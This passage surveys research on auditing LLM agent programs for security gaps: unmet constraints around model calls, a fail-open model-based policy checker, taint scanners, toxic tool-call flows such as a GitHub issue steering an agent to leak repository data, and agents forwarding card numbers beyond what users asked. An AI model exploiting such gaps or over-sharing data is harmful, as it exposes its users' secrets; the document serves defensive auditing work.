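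2. The second saw only this specification. It worked out how the call could fail and derived an *expected contract* that would prevent those failures.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that it enforced, with the line numbers.
4. The fourth saw the specification and compared the two contracts.

The second agent could include a constraint only if it prevented a concrete failure, rejected no legitimate behaviour, and wasn't already covered by the other constraints. For the office assistant, these rules would probably admit "the recipient must match the customer whose invoice is overdue" for reminders. They would exclude "email may go only to customers" if the bookkeeper also uses the assistant to write to suppliers. A call site with several jobs got a contract for each, so there are 579 contracts for 496 sites.

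The fourth agent gave each expected constraint one of five verdicts. *Satisfied* means that the program enforces it at the right stage, at the required strength and on every path through the code. The rest are gaps:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 2,699 expected constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Enforced only for some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | Nothing in the code corresponds to it | 15% |
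| Conflicting | The code permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Misplaced | Enforced too late or too weakly | 4% |

In total, 63% of the expected constraints are unmet. The unmet share is highest after the call, at 72%, even though nearly all the constraints that programs implement there are checked by code. Programs mostly check whether a reply parses, but the expected contracts also require it to make sense, for instance by naming a tool that the program offered. Developers built a capability boundary, the strongest kind of constraint, in only a quarter of the cases that called for one.

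### Checked at 82% of sites, complete at 5.3%

Code checks come both before and after the model call at 82% of the sites, but only 26 of the 492 sites with judged contracts (5.3%) satisfy everything in their contract. The median site satisfies a third of its contract.

The 5.3% rate of complete contracts is less independent evidence than it seems, because a very low rate follows almost automatically when 63% of constraints are unmet. A typical contract has four expected constraints. If each had a 37% chance of being satisfied, independently of the others, about $0.37^4$ of contracts, or roughly 2%, would be complete. The 63% and the median of a third describe the programs better, and they allow for the fact that the largest group of gaps is checks that exist but don't cover everything.

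A partial check can be weaker than it looks. Gemini CLI has an optional policy enforcer that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request fails, the code treats the call as allowed. Two later guards would have blocked the call if the checker had reported an error, but the enforcer has already turned the error into an approval. Weng and colleagues call this *fail-open handling*. It is one of ten patterns that cover 99% of the gaps, and it accounts for 44% of the conflicting verdicts.

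*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found similar unevenness in 157 open-source agent projects. Of the 148 projects in which an agent could run commands on the host machine, 92.6% had some kind of approval or authorisation control, but 30.4% had no sandboxing or isolation. Many had several ways to use the same capability, such as a shell tool and a plugin, and a control on one didn't always apply to the other. Only 5.1% of all the projects contained tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a mechanism was present in the repository, not whether it worked, so their figures are best used to check the general pattern.

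### Which gaps matter when the program runs

Because a gap in a contract isn't necessarily a security flaw, Weng and colleagues screened all 1,697 gaps by hand to see whether a bad reply could reach a consumer that would act on it. They excluded 83%, in many cases because the gap arose before there was any reply or because a later check stopped the bad value. Enforcing the missing constraint would break or narrow the route to harm for 114 of the remaining 290 gaps.

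They grouped the 114 gaps into 60 *mechanisms*, because several gaps can share a root cause. For each mechanism, they first confirmed in a sandbox that the program's own code would act on the bad value. They then tested whether a real model would produce that value, trying up to ten phrasings of the input. Two mechanisms needed no model reply.

Of the 60 mechanisms, 38 triggered, some without an attacker. JARVIS's model is supposed to pick from a list of candidate tools, but in all five runs it invented an identifier that wasn't on the list and happened to match a tool in the wider catalogue. Other mechanisms triggered rarely, such as the flaw in Codewhale's handling of code blocks, which counts as triggered after one success in ten runs. All the tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, in place of each system's usual one, so they show that a mechanism can trigger but not how often it would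 in normal use.

The model or the service running it prevented 15 of the 22 untriggered mechanisms from triggering by refusing to produce the bad value. The program had no adequate check of its own, so a developer who switched to a different model could lose that protection without changing any code.

Weng and colleagues then wrote the smallest code change that would enforce each missing constraint. These patches, between 1 and 366 lines long, stopped the original exploit for all 38 mechanisms and a variant of it for 35. They blocked 23 mechanisms completely. The other 15 still had some risk, for example because telling a good reply from a bad one required judgement about meaning. Fixes that only labelled untrusted text in the prompt did much worse. Of three such fixes, one removed the effect, one made no difference, and the third had no effect to remove. Weng and colleagues reported the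 38 mechanisms privately to the maintainers.

The severity scores support sorting outputs by consumer, but auditors also need to check machine values, which the decision-relevance rule leaves out. All nine mechanisms rated critical are at control-flow, execution or machine-value consumers. An auditor who read only the decision-relevant outputs could therefore miss a critical flaw, as with the email address that looks like plain data. Weng and colleagues include machine values when they recommend setting priorities by consumer type.

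### Models as analysts, authors as reviewers

LLM agents did the tracing, and they may not do it well. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models a program and asked whether text inserted into a prompt could influence a specific dangerous operation. The models scored between 50% and 63% on F1, which combines the share of reported flows that are real with the share of real flows that are reported. When they split the task, first settling whether the text affected the reply to that prompt and then asking about the code, scores rose to around 80%. Most of the flows still missed took indirect routes through frameworks, callbacks or several processing steps.

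Weng and colleagues also split the work into narrow steps. They started from the model's reply, so they didn't need to determine what happened inside the model. Their agents had to cite source lines for every claim. Human reviewers checked every step, though for the tracing they checked a sample of 885 items, up to 40 per system. If the agents missed indirect flows as Xu and colleagues' models did, 48% is probably an underestimate.

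The reviewers made 17,428 judgements. Two people labelled each item independently and a third settled 604 disagreements. The reported agreement is very high, between 0.91 and 0.99 on Gwet's AC1. This has the same form as the kappa that Stein used, but estimates agreement by chance differently:

$$P_e = \frac{1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2}{q - 1}$$

Here $q$ is the number of possible labels and $\pi_k$ is the share of judgements in which reviewers use label $k$. AC1 and Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, can differ widely when nearly every label is "correct". If two reviewers each mark 95% of items correct and agree on 93% of items, AC1 is 0.92 and kappa is 0.26.

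Kappa can be misleadingly low in such cases, so Weng and colleagues chose AC1, though they report both. But the low kappa also shows that while the reviewers agreed that most of the models' work was fine, they agreed much less about which parts weren't. In the example, each reviewer flags 5% of the items as wrong, but only 1.5% of the items are flagged by both. In the real reviews, AC1 was 0.92 and kappa was 0.33 on whether a specification was free of implementation details.

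All three reviewers were authors of the paper, and they checked answers that a model had already given, whereas Stein's raters didn't see the model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of seeing a model's answer first by having 410 people label excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions tended to adopt them, which also made the model look more accurate when the researchers scored it against the resulting labels. Their participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and tracing code leaves less room for interpretation, so the effect on Weng and colleagues' reviewers was probably smaller.

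There is some evidence that the reviewers didn't just approve the models' first results. Between those results and the final dataset, typed outputs grew from 870 to 917 and expected constraints from 2,438 to 2,699. The reviewers had also settled their guidelines on six pilot systems before the main review. The runtime study had weaker safeguards because the authors excluded 1,407 gaps by hand without an independent second review, though they cited source lines for each exclusion and decided in advance what would count as a successful trigger.

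The expected contracts are the most debatable part of the study, because the 63% depends on which constraints the second agent listed as necessary for each call. The first agent's specifications may also have carried over assumptions from the code it had read, so reviewers checked the specifications and expected contracts without access to the code. They flagged 48 specifications as not neutral, but leaving those out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. In addition, 15% of the expected constraints have no counterpart in the code, so the agents can't have copied those from it.

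These safeguards don't address the opposite worry, that the contracts may be too strict. Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might admit slightly different constraints. Their rule that each constraint must prevent a concrete failure helps, but a model also supplied the failures. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) recommend validating a model's output against human judgement and including an open model for comparison. Weng and colleagues did the first, but they ran all the agents that traced outputs and derived contracts on a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 63% could change with another model. This problem affects the runtime results less, since an exploit either works or doesn't.

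The 40 systems Weng and colleagues studied are all popular open-source projects, each examined at a single version. The systems cover six kinds of task, and larger ones didn't have noticeably more or fewer gaps for their number of constraints (a correlation of −0.07). This helps in generalising to other open-source agents, but Weng and colleagues acknowledge that closed-source agents may differ. Dai and colleagues can't test this either, because their 157 projects are also public and include some of the same agents, such as Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands.

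## Tracing backward from sensitive operations

Auditors can also work in the opposite direction from Weng and colleagues. The auditors list operations that can do harm, such as running a command or writing a file, find every place in the code that performs one, and trace backward to see whether model-controlled data can reach it. In the office assistant, a trace might begin at the line inside `run_command` that passes text to the operating system. That text is the function's argument, which the harness copied from a tool call the model wrote.

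The two directions miss different things. The recipient's address in a call to `send_email` isn't decision-relevant in Weng and colleagues' scheme, but a backward trace from the point where the program sends the message reaches the address almost immediately. However, a backward trace wouldn't find STORM's faulty check for "No", because the program uses that reply to choose a branch and doesn't pass it to a function on a list of dangerous ones.

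### Getting past the model call

Xu and colleagues point out that CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used code scanners, never mark the value returned by a model call as a source. The scanners therefore lose track of data at the call and do not trace the full path from a web page through the model to a shell command.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, avoided the problem by following function calls instead of data. Their tool, LLMSmith, looks for remote code execution (RCE), which lets an outsider run code on someone else's machine. They applied it to frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build LLM applications. It works in a loop:

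1. Start from a function that executes code, such as Python's `exec`, and search the whole project for files that mention it.
2. Map which functions call which, but only in those files, and pick out the callers.
3. Repeat the search for each caller, until it reaches a function that application developers use directly or runs out of callers.

In the framework LangChain, one such chain runs from `exec` through a tool for running Python to a function that creates an agent for analysing tables. No line of code calls the Python tool by name, because the agent object runs whatever tools it holds. LLMSmith recovers such implicit links by finding where the program creates the tool object. It recovered six of the eight in the chains.

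Searching only the relevant files made LLMSmith much faster. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds. PyCG, the call-mapping program it builds on, found 13 when run by itself and had produced nothing for LangChain after more than 24 hours.

Liu and colleagues then checked the chains by hand and could trigger arbitrary code execution through 44 of them. By their figures, only one of the other seven had been extracted wrongly. In the other six, outsiders couldn't control what reached the dangerous function, or the framework contained the damage. The agent Auto-GPT, for example, had two chains ending in code execution but no vulnerability, because it ran the code in a container isolated from the host machine. Liu and colleagues found 20 vulnerabilities across the 11 frameworks, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17.

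*TaintP2X*, which He, Wang and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, automates the step that Liu and colleagues had done by hand. It treats the model's output as a taint source. It lists 97 source functions, 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries that wrap the providers' functions. Developers also write their own wrappers, so TaintP2X has an LLM read the code around each known call and decide whether the enclosing function also returns model output. TaintP2X lists 236 sink functions, including ones that run code, open files, query databases and make web requests.

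TaintP2X traces in both directions. If $S_f$ is the set of functions that tainted data can reach going forward from a source, and $S_b$ is the set that can feed a sink going backward, then a complete path must pass through their overlap:

$$I = S_f \cap S_b$$

For each function in $I$, the program checks whether an unbroken flow of data connects a source to a sink. An LLM then discards paths whose prompt is entirely fixed text, since no outsider can influence it, and paths where the code adequately checks or cleans the data. Discarding fixed prompts makes sense in a search for prompt injection, but it can miss cases where the model produces a harmful command by mistake.

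Of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27 and LLMSmith found 17. Most of the difference came from TaintP2X's longer list of sinks. Of the 22 vulnerabilities that involve running code, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. The other 13 involve databases, files or web requests, which LLMSmith wasn't built to look for, and TaintP2X found nine of them. The 35 also included vulnerabilities from LLMSmith's study, which probably helped its score.

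He and colleagues then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 open-source repositories. Filtering by the LLM raised the share of correct reports from 36% (95 of 263) to 68% (78 of 114). The number of correct reports fell by 17, but the published results list only four real flaws as missed, and He and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some of the remaining false reports occurred because TaintP2X treated calls that start a program without a shell like the riskier calls that use one.

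The study reports 101 paths in 75 repositories. He and colleagues submitted 40 issues to maintainers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. The other 33 could be false alarms, or maintainers may not have reviewed them yet.

### Agent Audit, step by step

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that checks code and configuration files. It scans about 22,000 lines of Python in under a second, which is fast enough to run on every code change.

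Agent Audit begins by looking for functions that the model can call. Developers usually mark these, for example by writing `@tool` above the function, and Agent Audit recognises 12 such patterns. It gives a suspicious operation a starting confidence of 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 inside an ordinary function.

The scanner then marks sources, which include every function's parameters, replies from models called through LangChain, and data from web requests. Because the model fills in a tool's parameters, marking them as sources avoids having to trace data through the model. The analysis of `run_command` can start with its argument, regardless of how the argument got there.

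Next, Agent Audit builds a data-flow graph for each function from the structure of its code. If `run_command` copied its argument into a variable called `cmd` and then added a folder name, the graph would have an arrow from the argument to `cmd` and another from `cmd` to the combined text.

If the data passes through a *sanitiser*, a step meant to make it safe, Agent Audit multiplies the confidence by 0.20. The sanitisers it recognises include a function that puts quotation marks around text for a shell, database queries that keep data separate from commands, and `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type.

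It then searches the graph outward from the sources, one arrow at a time, for sinks such as `eval()`, `subprocess.run()` and the function that executes a database query. Findings of 0.92 or more go into the top tier, "block", which calls for immediate action. The other tiers are "warn" from 0.60, "info" from 0.30 and "suppressed" below that. With only the adjustments described so far, the tiers work out like this:

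| Where the operation is | Sanitiser on the path? | Confidence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool function | No | 0.90 | Warn |
| Tool function | Yes | 0.18 | Suppressed |
| Ordinary function | No | 0.55 | Info |
| Ordinary function | Yes | 0.11 | Suppressed |

More than 20 other mechanisms adjust the scores, for instance when the code is a test, so real results can differ. But the discount for a type check looks too large. If `run_command` checks only that its argument is text, a harmful command will pass, yet the discount alone would hide the finding. Zhang, Nian and Zhao acknowledge that they set the thresholds by experiment, not from a formal model.

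A separate part of Agent Audit reads MCP configuration files, which list the servers an agent connects to and what each may access. It supports nine formats and checks for problems such as access to too much of the file system, an unverified server, exposed secrets, and missing sandboxing or authentication. It also compares tools across servers, because a malicious server can offer a tool with nearly the same name as a trusted server's tool. If the wholesale firm's supplier had a server with access to the firm's whole disk, an auditor would find that in the configuration file, not in any tool's code.

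### Forty flaws out of 42

Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 flaws, some of them reconstructions of published vulnerabilities. They compared it with Semgrep and with Bandit, a security scanner for Python:

| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False positives | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported recall (share of flaws found) | 95.2% | 23.8% | 29.7% |

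Bandit's hits and misses add up to 37 instead of 42. Its reported recall is 11 out of 37, or about 30%, but out of 42 it would be 26%. The paper doesn't explain the missing five, which may be flaws in files that Bandit can't read.

The same authors built the scanner and the benchmark, and the benchmark suits the scanner. Of the 42 flaws, 10 are in MCP configurations and 12 are exposed credentials. Semgrep found none of the configuration flaws and one of the exposed credentials. It found nine of the other 20, about half as many as Agent Audit, compared with a quarter as many across all 42. The comparison is still useful to a developer who relies on Semgrep alone, since configuration files are part of an agent's security.

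Both of Agent Audit's misses were in a sample that mixed TypeScript with documentation. One was a password or key in a text document, and the other needed a rule that the developers hadn't written yet. All six false positives came from the rules for MCP configurations.

The low ratio of six false positives to 40 real findings comes from samples chosen for their flaws. It may not hold in a large program where nearly all the code is harmless, because the same rules have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

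### A local agent's own code

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested their rules on a large program as well as on known flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, which they published in June 2026, is an audit of the harness, which they call the runtime, of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can use the shell, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging accounts, with all the rights of the person who starts it.

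Zhang, Li and colleagues chose their sinks by drawing the program's trust boundaries. At each boundary they asked what untrusted data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands in between. They ended up with five kinds of boundary:

| What crosses the boundary | Sinks | What a guard should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering a prompt | Prompt builder, memory writer | The text is safe to mix with trusted instructions |
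| Data entering an executor | Shell commands, code evaluation, loading of add-on skills | The data is safe to execute |
| An action on a local resource | File and sandbox operations | The action stays within its permitted folder or size |
| Data leaving the machine | Web requests, logs, error messages | The address or message is safe to send |
| A request to a function | Entry points, installation of skills | The caller has permission |

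This list is broader than the sinks in LLMSmith or TaintP2X. Writing to an agent's memory does no direct damage, for example, but a later prompt may include the stored text as if it came from a trusted source.

From these categories, Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote 47 new rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, under the name ClawAudit. Many of the rules look for a risky operation in a function that doesn't contain the matching guard. The researchers derived them from 229 OpenClaw security advisories, which are notices about vulnerabilities, published before April 2026. They then tested the rules once on 217 later advisories:

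| Scanner | Recall with standard rules | Recall with ClawAudit added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

This is stronger evidence than Agent Audit's benchmark because it comes from testing on later flaws, though it covers only one program. Of all 446 advisories, 15 concerned symbolic links, which are files that point to other files and can lead a program out of its permitted folder. Semgrep detected none of these with its standard rules and 13 with ClawAudit.

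But Zhang, Li and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if a rule flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix that flaw. A rule that fires often will sometimes flag the right file by chance, and these rules fire often. On a current version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 source files, Semgrep with the new rules produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL produced 3,756.

Zhang, Li and colleagues inspected 25 findings from each of the two scanners, and six of the 50 were real examples of the pattern the rule describes. Each of the six came from a different, narrowly written rule. The share of real findings among all 7,229 is probably below the sample's 12%, because the rules that fired most often produced none and the researchers spread the sample across rules instead of drawing it at random.

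Many false alarms occurred because the rules identified untrusted data by variable name, so they could flag a path that only the computer's owner can set. Others occurred because the guard was in a separate helper function. Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend using the narrow rules on their own and combining the broad ones with taint analysis or another check of what the code means.

Taint analysis can also be too slow on a program this large. Of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, 21 didn't finish within four hours, including the one for command injection. Some flaws also don't show in the code. For example, code that checks a list of forbidden addresses looks the same whether or not the list is complete. The advisories included 16 incomplete lists of this kind, and CodeQL detected only half of them, even with ClawAudit.

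### Three tools with the same command

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, argues that finding a sensitive operation is only the start of an analysis. Cui gives an example of three agent tools that each run a command. Applied to the office assistant, they might be three versions of `run_command`:

| Version | Can the model's argument affect the command? | Visible guard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the argument as written | Yes | None |
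| Replaces the argument with one fixed conversion command | No | Not needed against the argument |
| Runs the argument if it is on an approved list | Yes | The list |

A scanner that looks only for command execution would report all three versions identically. The first needs urgent attention, the second can do only one thing, and the risk of the third depends on the approved list.

Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, collects evidence about each sensitive operation $o$ that it finds:

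$$C(o) = \langle R, S, D, T, P, G, E \rangle$$

- $R$ is the operation's relevance to the agent, such as whether it sits inside a tool.
- $S$ is the source of the data.
- $D$ is evidence that the operation depends on that source.
- $T$ is any trust boundary that the data crosses.
- $P$ is the privilege under which the operation runs.
- $G$ is any possible guard.
- $E$ is the kind of effect outside the program.

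For the office assistant's `send_email`, $S$ would be the recipient and text in the tool's arguments, $P$ the bookkeeper's mailbox token, $G$ empty, and $E$ a message to an outside service.

AgentSecGraph draws these as a small graph around each operation. Most of the links have names beginning with "may", such as "may_data_depend_on" and "may_guard". The first means the code shows a possible route for the data, though the data may never take it when the program runs. The second means the program has something that looks like a defence but may not work. Weng and colleagues found that 39% of expected constraints are only partly enforced, which is a good reason for this caution.

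### From 23,866 candidates to one vulnerability

Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 open-source agent repositories. It found 23,866 candidate operations in 65 of them, in 51 minutes on a laptop. It recovered evidence of a dependency on some source for 41.15% of the candidates and evidence of a possible guard for 12.88%. The results varied widely by type of operation:

| Operation | Candidates | Dependency evidence | Possible guard |
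|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an external tool | 5,344 | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Writing a file | 5,013 | 84.1% | 12.6% |
| Running a command | 2,722 | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Deleting a file | 583 | 40.3% | 51.3% |
| Sending a message or email | 164 | 42.7% | 19.5% |

These percentages describe what the analyser could recover, and Cui warns against reading them as rates of vulnerability. The figure for browser control is only 1.9%, probably because the analyser can't follow how browser tools receive their instructions. Models must often influence browsers, since the purpose of such a tool is to let a model choose where to click.

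AgentSecGraph found dependency evidence for 9,821 candidates (41%), but it recognised a specific agent framework's code surrounding only 749 candidates (3.14%). In most of the 9,821 cases, then, it had no framework evidence that the operation belonged to a tool the model could call. Some of the data may come from a settings file or a person at a keyboard, so the 41% also doesn't measure the share of operations that a model can influence.

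The seven listed items also provide less evidence than their number suggests. AgentSecGraph recovered no information about privilege for any candidate, so an auditor still has to find out which account or token each operation uses. It filled in the outside effect automatically from the type of operation. The counts for sources, dependencies and trust boundaries were identical, so Cui reports them as one result.

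Cui reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions to build a reference set. For example, Cui might replace the final step with a harmless stand-in and check what data reached it. One behaviour was a confirmed vulnerability, and another awaited disclosure to the developers. In the other 20, the program performed the sensitive operation, but its guards or intended use meant that this wasn't a vulnerability under the tested conditions.

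Cui picked cases that could feasibly be reproduced and used a panel of five models to help decide what to look at first, so one in 22 isn't an estimate of how many sensitive operations are dangerous. It does illustrate that a sink isn't necessarily a vulnerability. A coding agent is supposed to run commands that a model wrote, so a scanner that reported every such command as a flaw would mostly be reporting intended behaviour. To call a command a vulnerability, an auditor has to know who can influence it, whether any guard works, what account the command runs under and what harm could follow.

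Cui therefore treats a sink as a place to start looking. A lightweight scan can collect candidate sinks and the evidence around them, so people can focus on the few that seem exposed. In the office assistant, `send_email` would be near the top of the list because the model chooses the recipient and nothing checks that choice.

### Where the trace breaks

The five tools differ in how far they can follow data and in which languages:

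| Tool | Does it follow data from one function to another? | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | No, it follows calls, and people check the data | Python |
| TaintP2X | Yes | Python |
| Agent Audit | No | Python, with only text patterns for JavaScript and TypeScript |
| AgentSecGraph | Not across a whole program | Python, with weaker tracing for JavaScript and TypeScript |
| ClawAudit | Mostly no | JavaScript and TypeScript |

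Programmers routinely split work between functions. If `run_command` passed its argument to a helper function in another file, and the helper ran the command, Agent Audit would find nothing dangerous in the tool itself. It could still flag the helper, because it marks every function's parameters as sources, but the starting confidence would drop from 0.90 to 0.55. The finding would then appear as information in a longer list instead of as a warning. ClawAudit can make the opposite error and raise a false alarm about protected code when the guard is in a helper function.

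An agent may load its tools from a plugin folder or build the tool list from a settings file when it runs, so no line of source code connects a tool's name to its function. He et al. report that TaintP2X struggles when a program chooses its modules or generates code at run time, which they say is common in LLM applications. Cui cites tools being registered at run time as a reason for incomplete evidence.

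Python is a reasonable first language for a scanner to support, since 51 of Cui's 67 repositories are mainly written in it. But OpenClaw is written in JavaScript and TypeScript, and some agents use Rust, Go or C#. An auditor who runs a Python scanner on one of these could get a short list of findings because the scanner couldn't parse most of the program.

Remote tools cause the most serious gap, because an agent that connects to an MCP server never receives the tools' code. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 known vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers, of which 43 (81%) were *taint-style*, meaning that untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. Backward tracing is designed to find these flaws, but it requires the server's code.

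The descriptions the agent does receive aren't much help. In a sample of 1,856 tools from 100 servers, Shi and colleagues found security information in only 7% of the main descriptions. Only 325 tools had any annotations, such as a read-only label.

An auditor can download an open-source server's code and analyse it separately, though the operator may be running a different version. If the server is closed, Agent Audit can connect to it, list its tools and check their descriptions for suspicious instructions without running them. This check would miss a flaw in the code of a tool with a harmless description.

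## What an agent's tools can do in combination

An auditor could read the code of every tool, find no flaws, and still approve an unsafe agent. In the office assistant, `query_accounts` and `send_email` each work as intended, but together they let the model email the customer ledger to a stranger. No code connects the two tools, because the model passes the data between them.

Tools can also pass data to each other without going through the model. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three tools. The first reads an API key (a password that a program uses with an online service) and keeps it in memory that all the tools share. The second writes the shared memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to a remote debugging service. Each step is ordinary, but together they give the key to a service that doesn't need it. The key may never appear in the conversation,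 so a reviewer who read only the transcript could miss the leak.

Checking combinations by hand quickly becomes impractical as tools are added. An agent with $n$ tools has $2^n$ possible sets of tools, which is 16 for the office assistant and more than a million for an agent with 20 tools. The order of the calls matters too. Researchers have therefore built programs that map the possible combinations.

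### Toxic flows

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, calls a dangerous sequence of tool calls a *toxic flow*. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines it as one that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a point where the data can leave. No single step has to be malicious. In Invariant Labs' best-known case, text planted in a GitHub issue led an agent to leak data from a repository it could access. Invariant Labs stressed that such problems arise "even with fully trusted tools".

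*Toxic flow analysis* represents the possible sequences of tool calls as a graph. It marks how far each tool's data can be trusted, how sensitive the data is, and whether the tool could send data out. It then looks for dangerous sequences and scores them. Invariant Labs released a preview of the analysis in MCP-scan, its scanner for the agents and MCP servers on a user's machine. The analysis can also use data recorded while agents run.

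The route from `read_inbox` through `query_accounts` to `send_email` in the office assistant's threat model is a toxic flow. A shorter one uses only `read_inbox` and `send_email`, because the mailbox contains both confidential messages and text from strangers. Removing `query_accounts` would therefore protect the ledger but not the mail.

Invariant Labs gave no accuracy figures with the preview. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) calls the method an emerging technique and rates it "Assess". The method's results can only be as good as the labels on the tools. Because a model can call its tools in almost any order, the analysis will nearly always find a possible toxic flow in an agent that has all the ingredients for one. An auditor can use the map to identify which agents need attention, but not to measure how much data they send where it shouldn't go.

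### More than the user meant to send

An agent can leak data by combining tools even when there is no attacker. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies *data over-exposure*, in which an agent sends a third party more data than the user intended or the task requires. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent Pokee to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, and the model forwards all of it, including the credit card number and security code.

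They define the over-exposed data as:

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

$D_{total}$ is everything the source tool returned, and $D_{trans}$ is the part of it that the agent sent. $D_{int}$ is what the user asked to send, and $D_{nec}$ is whatever else the task requires. Suppose `query_accounts` returns Harlow's invoice number, amount due and credit limit. A reminder needs the invoice number and the amount. If the email also includes the credit limit, the credit limit is over-exposed data, even though the agent wrote to the right customer at the bookkeeper's request.

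AgentRaft builds a graph of the agent's tool functions, with an arrow wherever one function's output could supply another's input. It rules out impossible pairs with a quick comparison of data types, then uses a language model to rule out pairs that make no sense given the functions' descriptions and parameter names. From this graph, AgentRaft lists every loop-free path from a function that retrieves user data to one that sends data to a third party.

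AgentRaft then tests each path by writing five realistic requests and running the agent on them. Before writing a request, it fixes the set of fields the user wants to share, $D_{int}$. Three language models vote on whether any other field in the outgoing message was necessary.

Lin and colleagues built four test agents with 233 functions and mapped the connections between the functions by hand. AgentRaft found 653 of the 720 real connections and reported 42 false ones, for an F1 score of 92.3%. It reported over-exposure on 319 paths, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of them (92.5%).

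The paper also reports that AgentRaft reached 98.7% coverage with 150 requests, finding 75 of 76 affected paths in one test agent, compared with less than 20% coverage for randomly generated requests. But those 76 were paths that AgentRaft had found earlier and reviewers had confirmed, so the coverage figure doesn't account for paths it has never found.

Lin and colleagues then ran five existing agents with the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each path test five times and counted it as a failure if the agent over-exposed data in any run. The agents failed 759 of 2,337 tests (32%). They over-exposed data in 26% of individual runs, ranging from 12% for Claude Code to 34% for Codex. Since the model was the same, the differences probably come from the harnesses, for example from how much retrieved text each one keeps. These rates don't measure how often the products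 leak data in ordinary use, because Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI normally run on their makers' own models.

### When the description is wrong

AgentRaft's graph relies on tool descriptions, and so does the model when it picks a tool. Neither the model nor MCP checks that a description matches the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a mismatch for a tool $T$ as:

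$$\mathrm{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\mathrm{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\mathrm{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\mathrm{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\mathrm{claim}})$$

$\Phi$ stands for what the tool does and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings, as claimed in the description or as actual in the code. For the tool's function, a mismatch in either direction counts. For side effects, only undeclared ones count, so a description that warns of an effect that never happens is acceptable. Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types:

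| Type | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
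| Change of state | Search local files by name | Also loosens the folder's permissions |
| Data leak | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query to an outside server |

DCIChecker collects a tool's description and its code, including helper functions up to three calls away. It then prompts a language model with two opposite questions, whether the description and code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. On 400 real tools that people had labelled, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked about consistency. When asked about inconsistency, it found them all, but about a fifth of its reports were wrong. DCIChecker makes a third call when the two answers conflict, which brought precision to 96% and recall to 97%.

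DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.9%. The rate is 11.2% among tools with a usable description and code to compare. Of the 2,214 servers, 35% had at least one mismatched tool.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Of the 400 labelled tools, 200 were ones that DCIChecker had passed as consistent, and people found mismatches in five of them. If the same 2.5% applies to all 15,123 tools that it passed, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatched tools. The true rate would then be about 13% and recall about 83%, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

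In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a mismatch rate of about 13%, but they counted servers instead of tools. They compared the functions in each server's code with its public documentation, and classed 1,393 of 10,240 servers as a partial or rare match, meaning that the documentation and code matched by less than 80%. They ignored documented functions that were missing from the code. Their figure is also a weaker measure of what a model sees, because a function missing from a project's front page may still have an accurate tool description.

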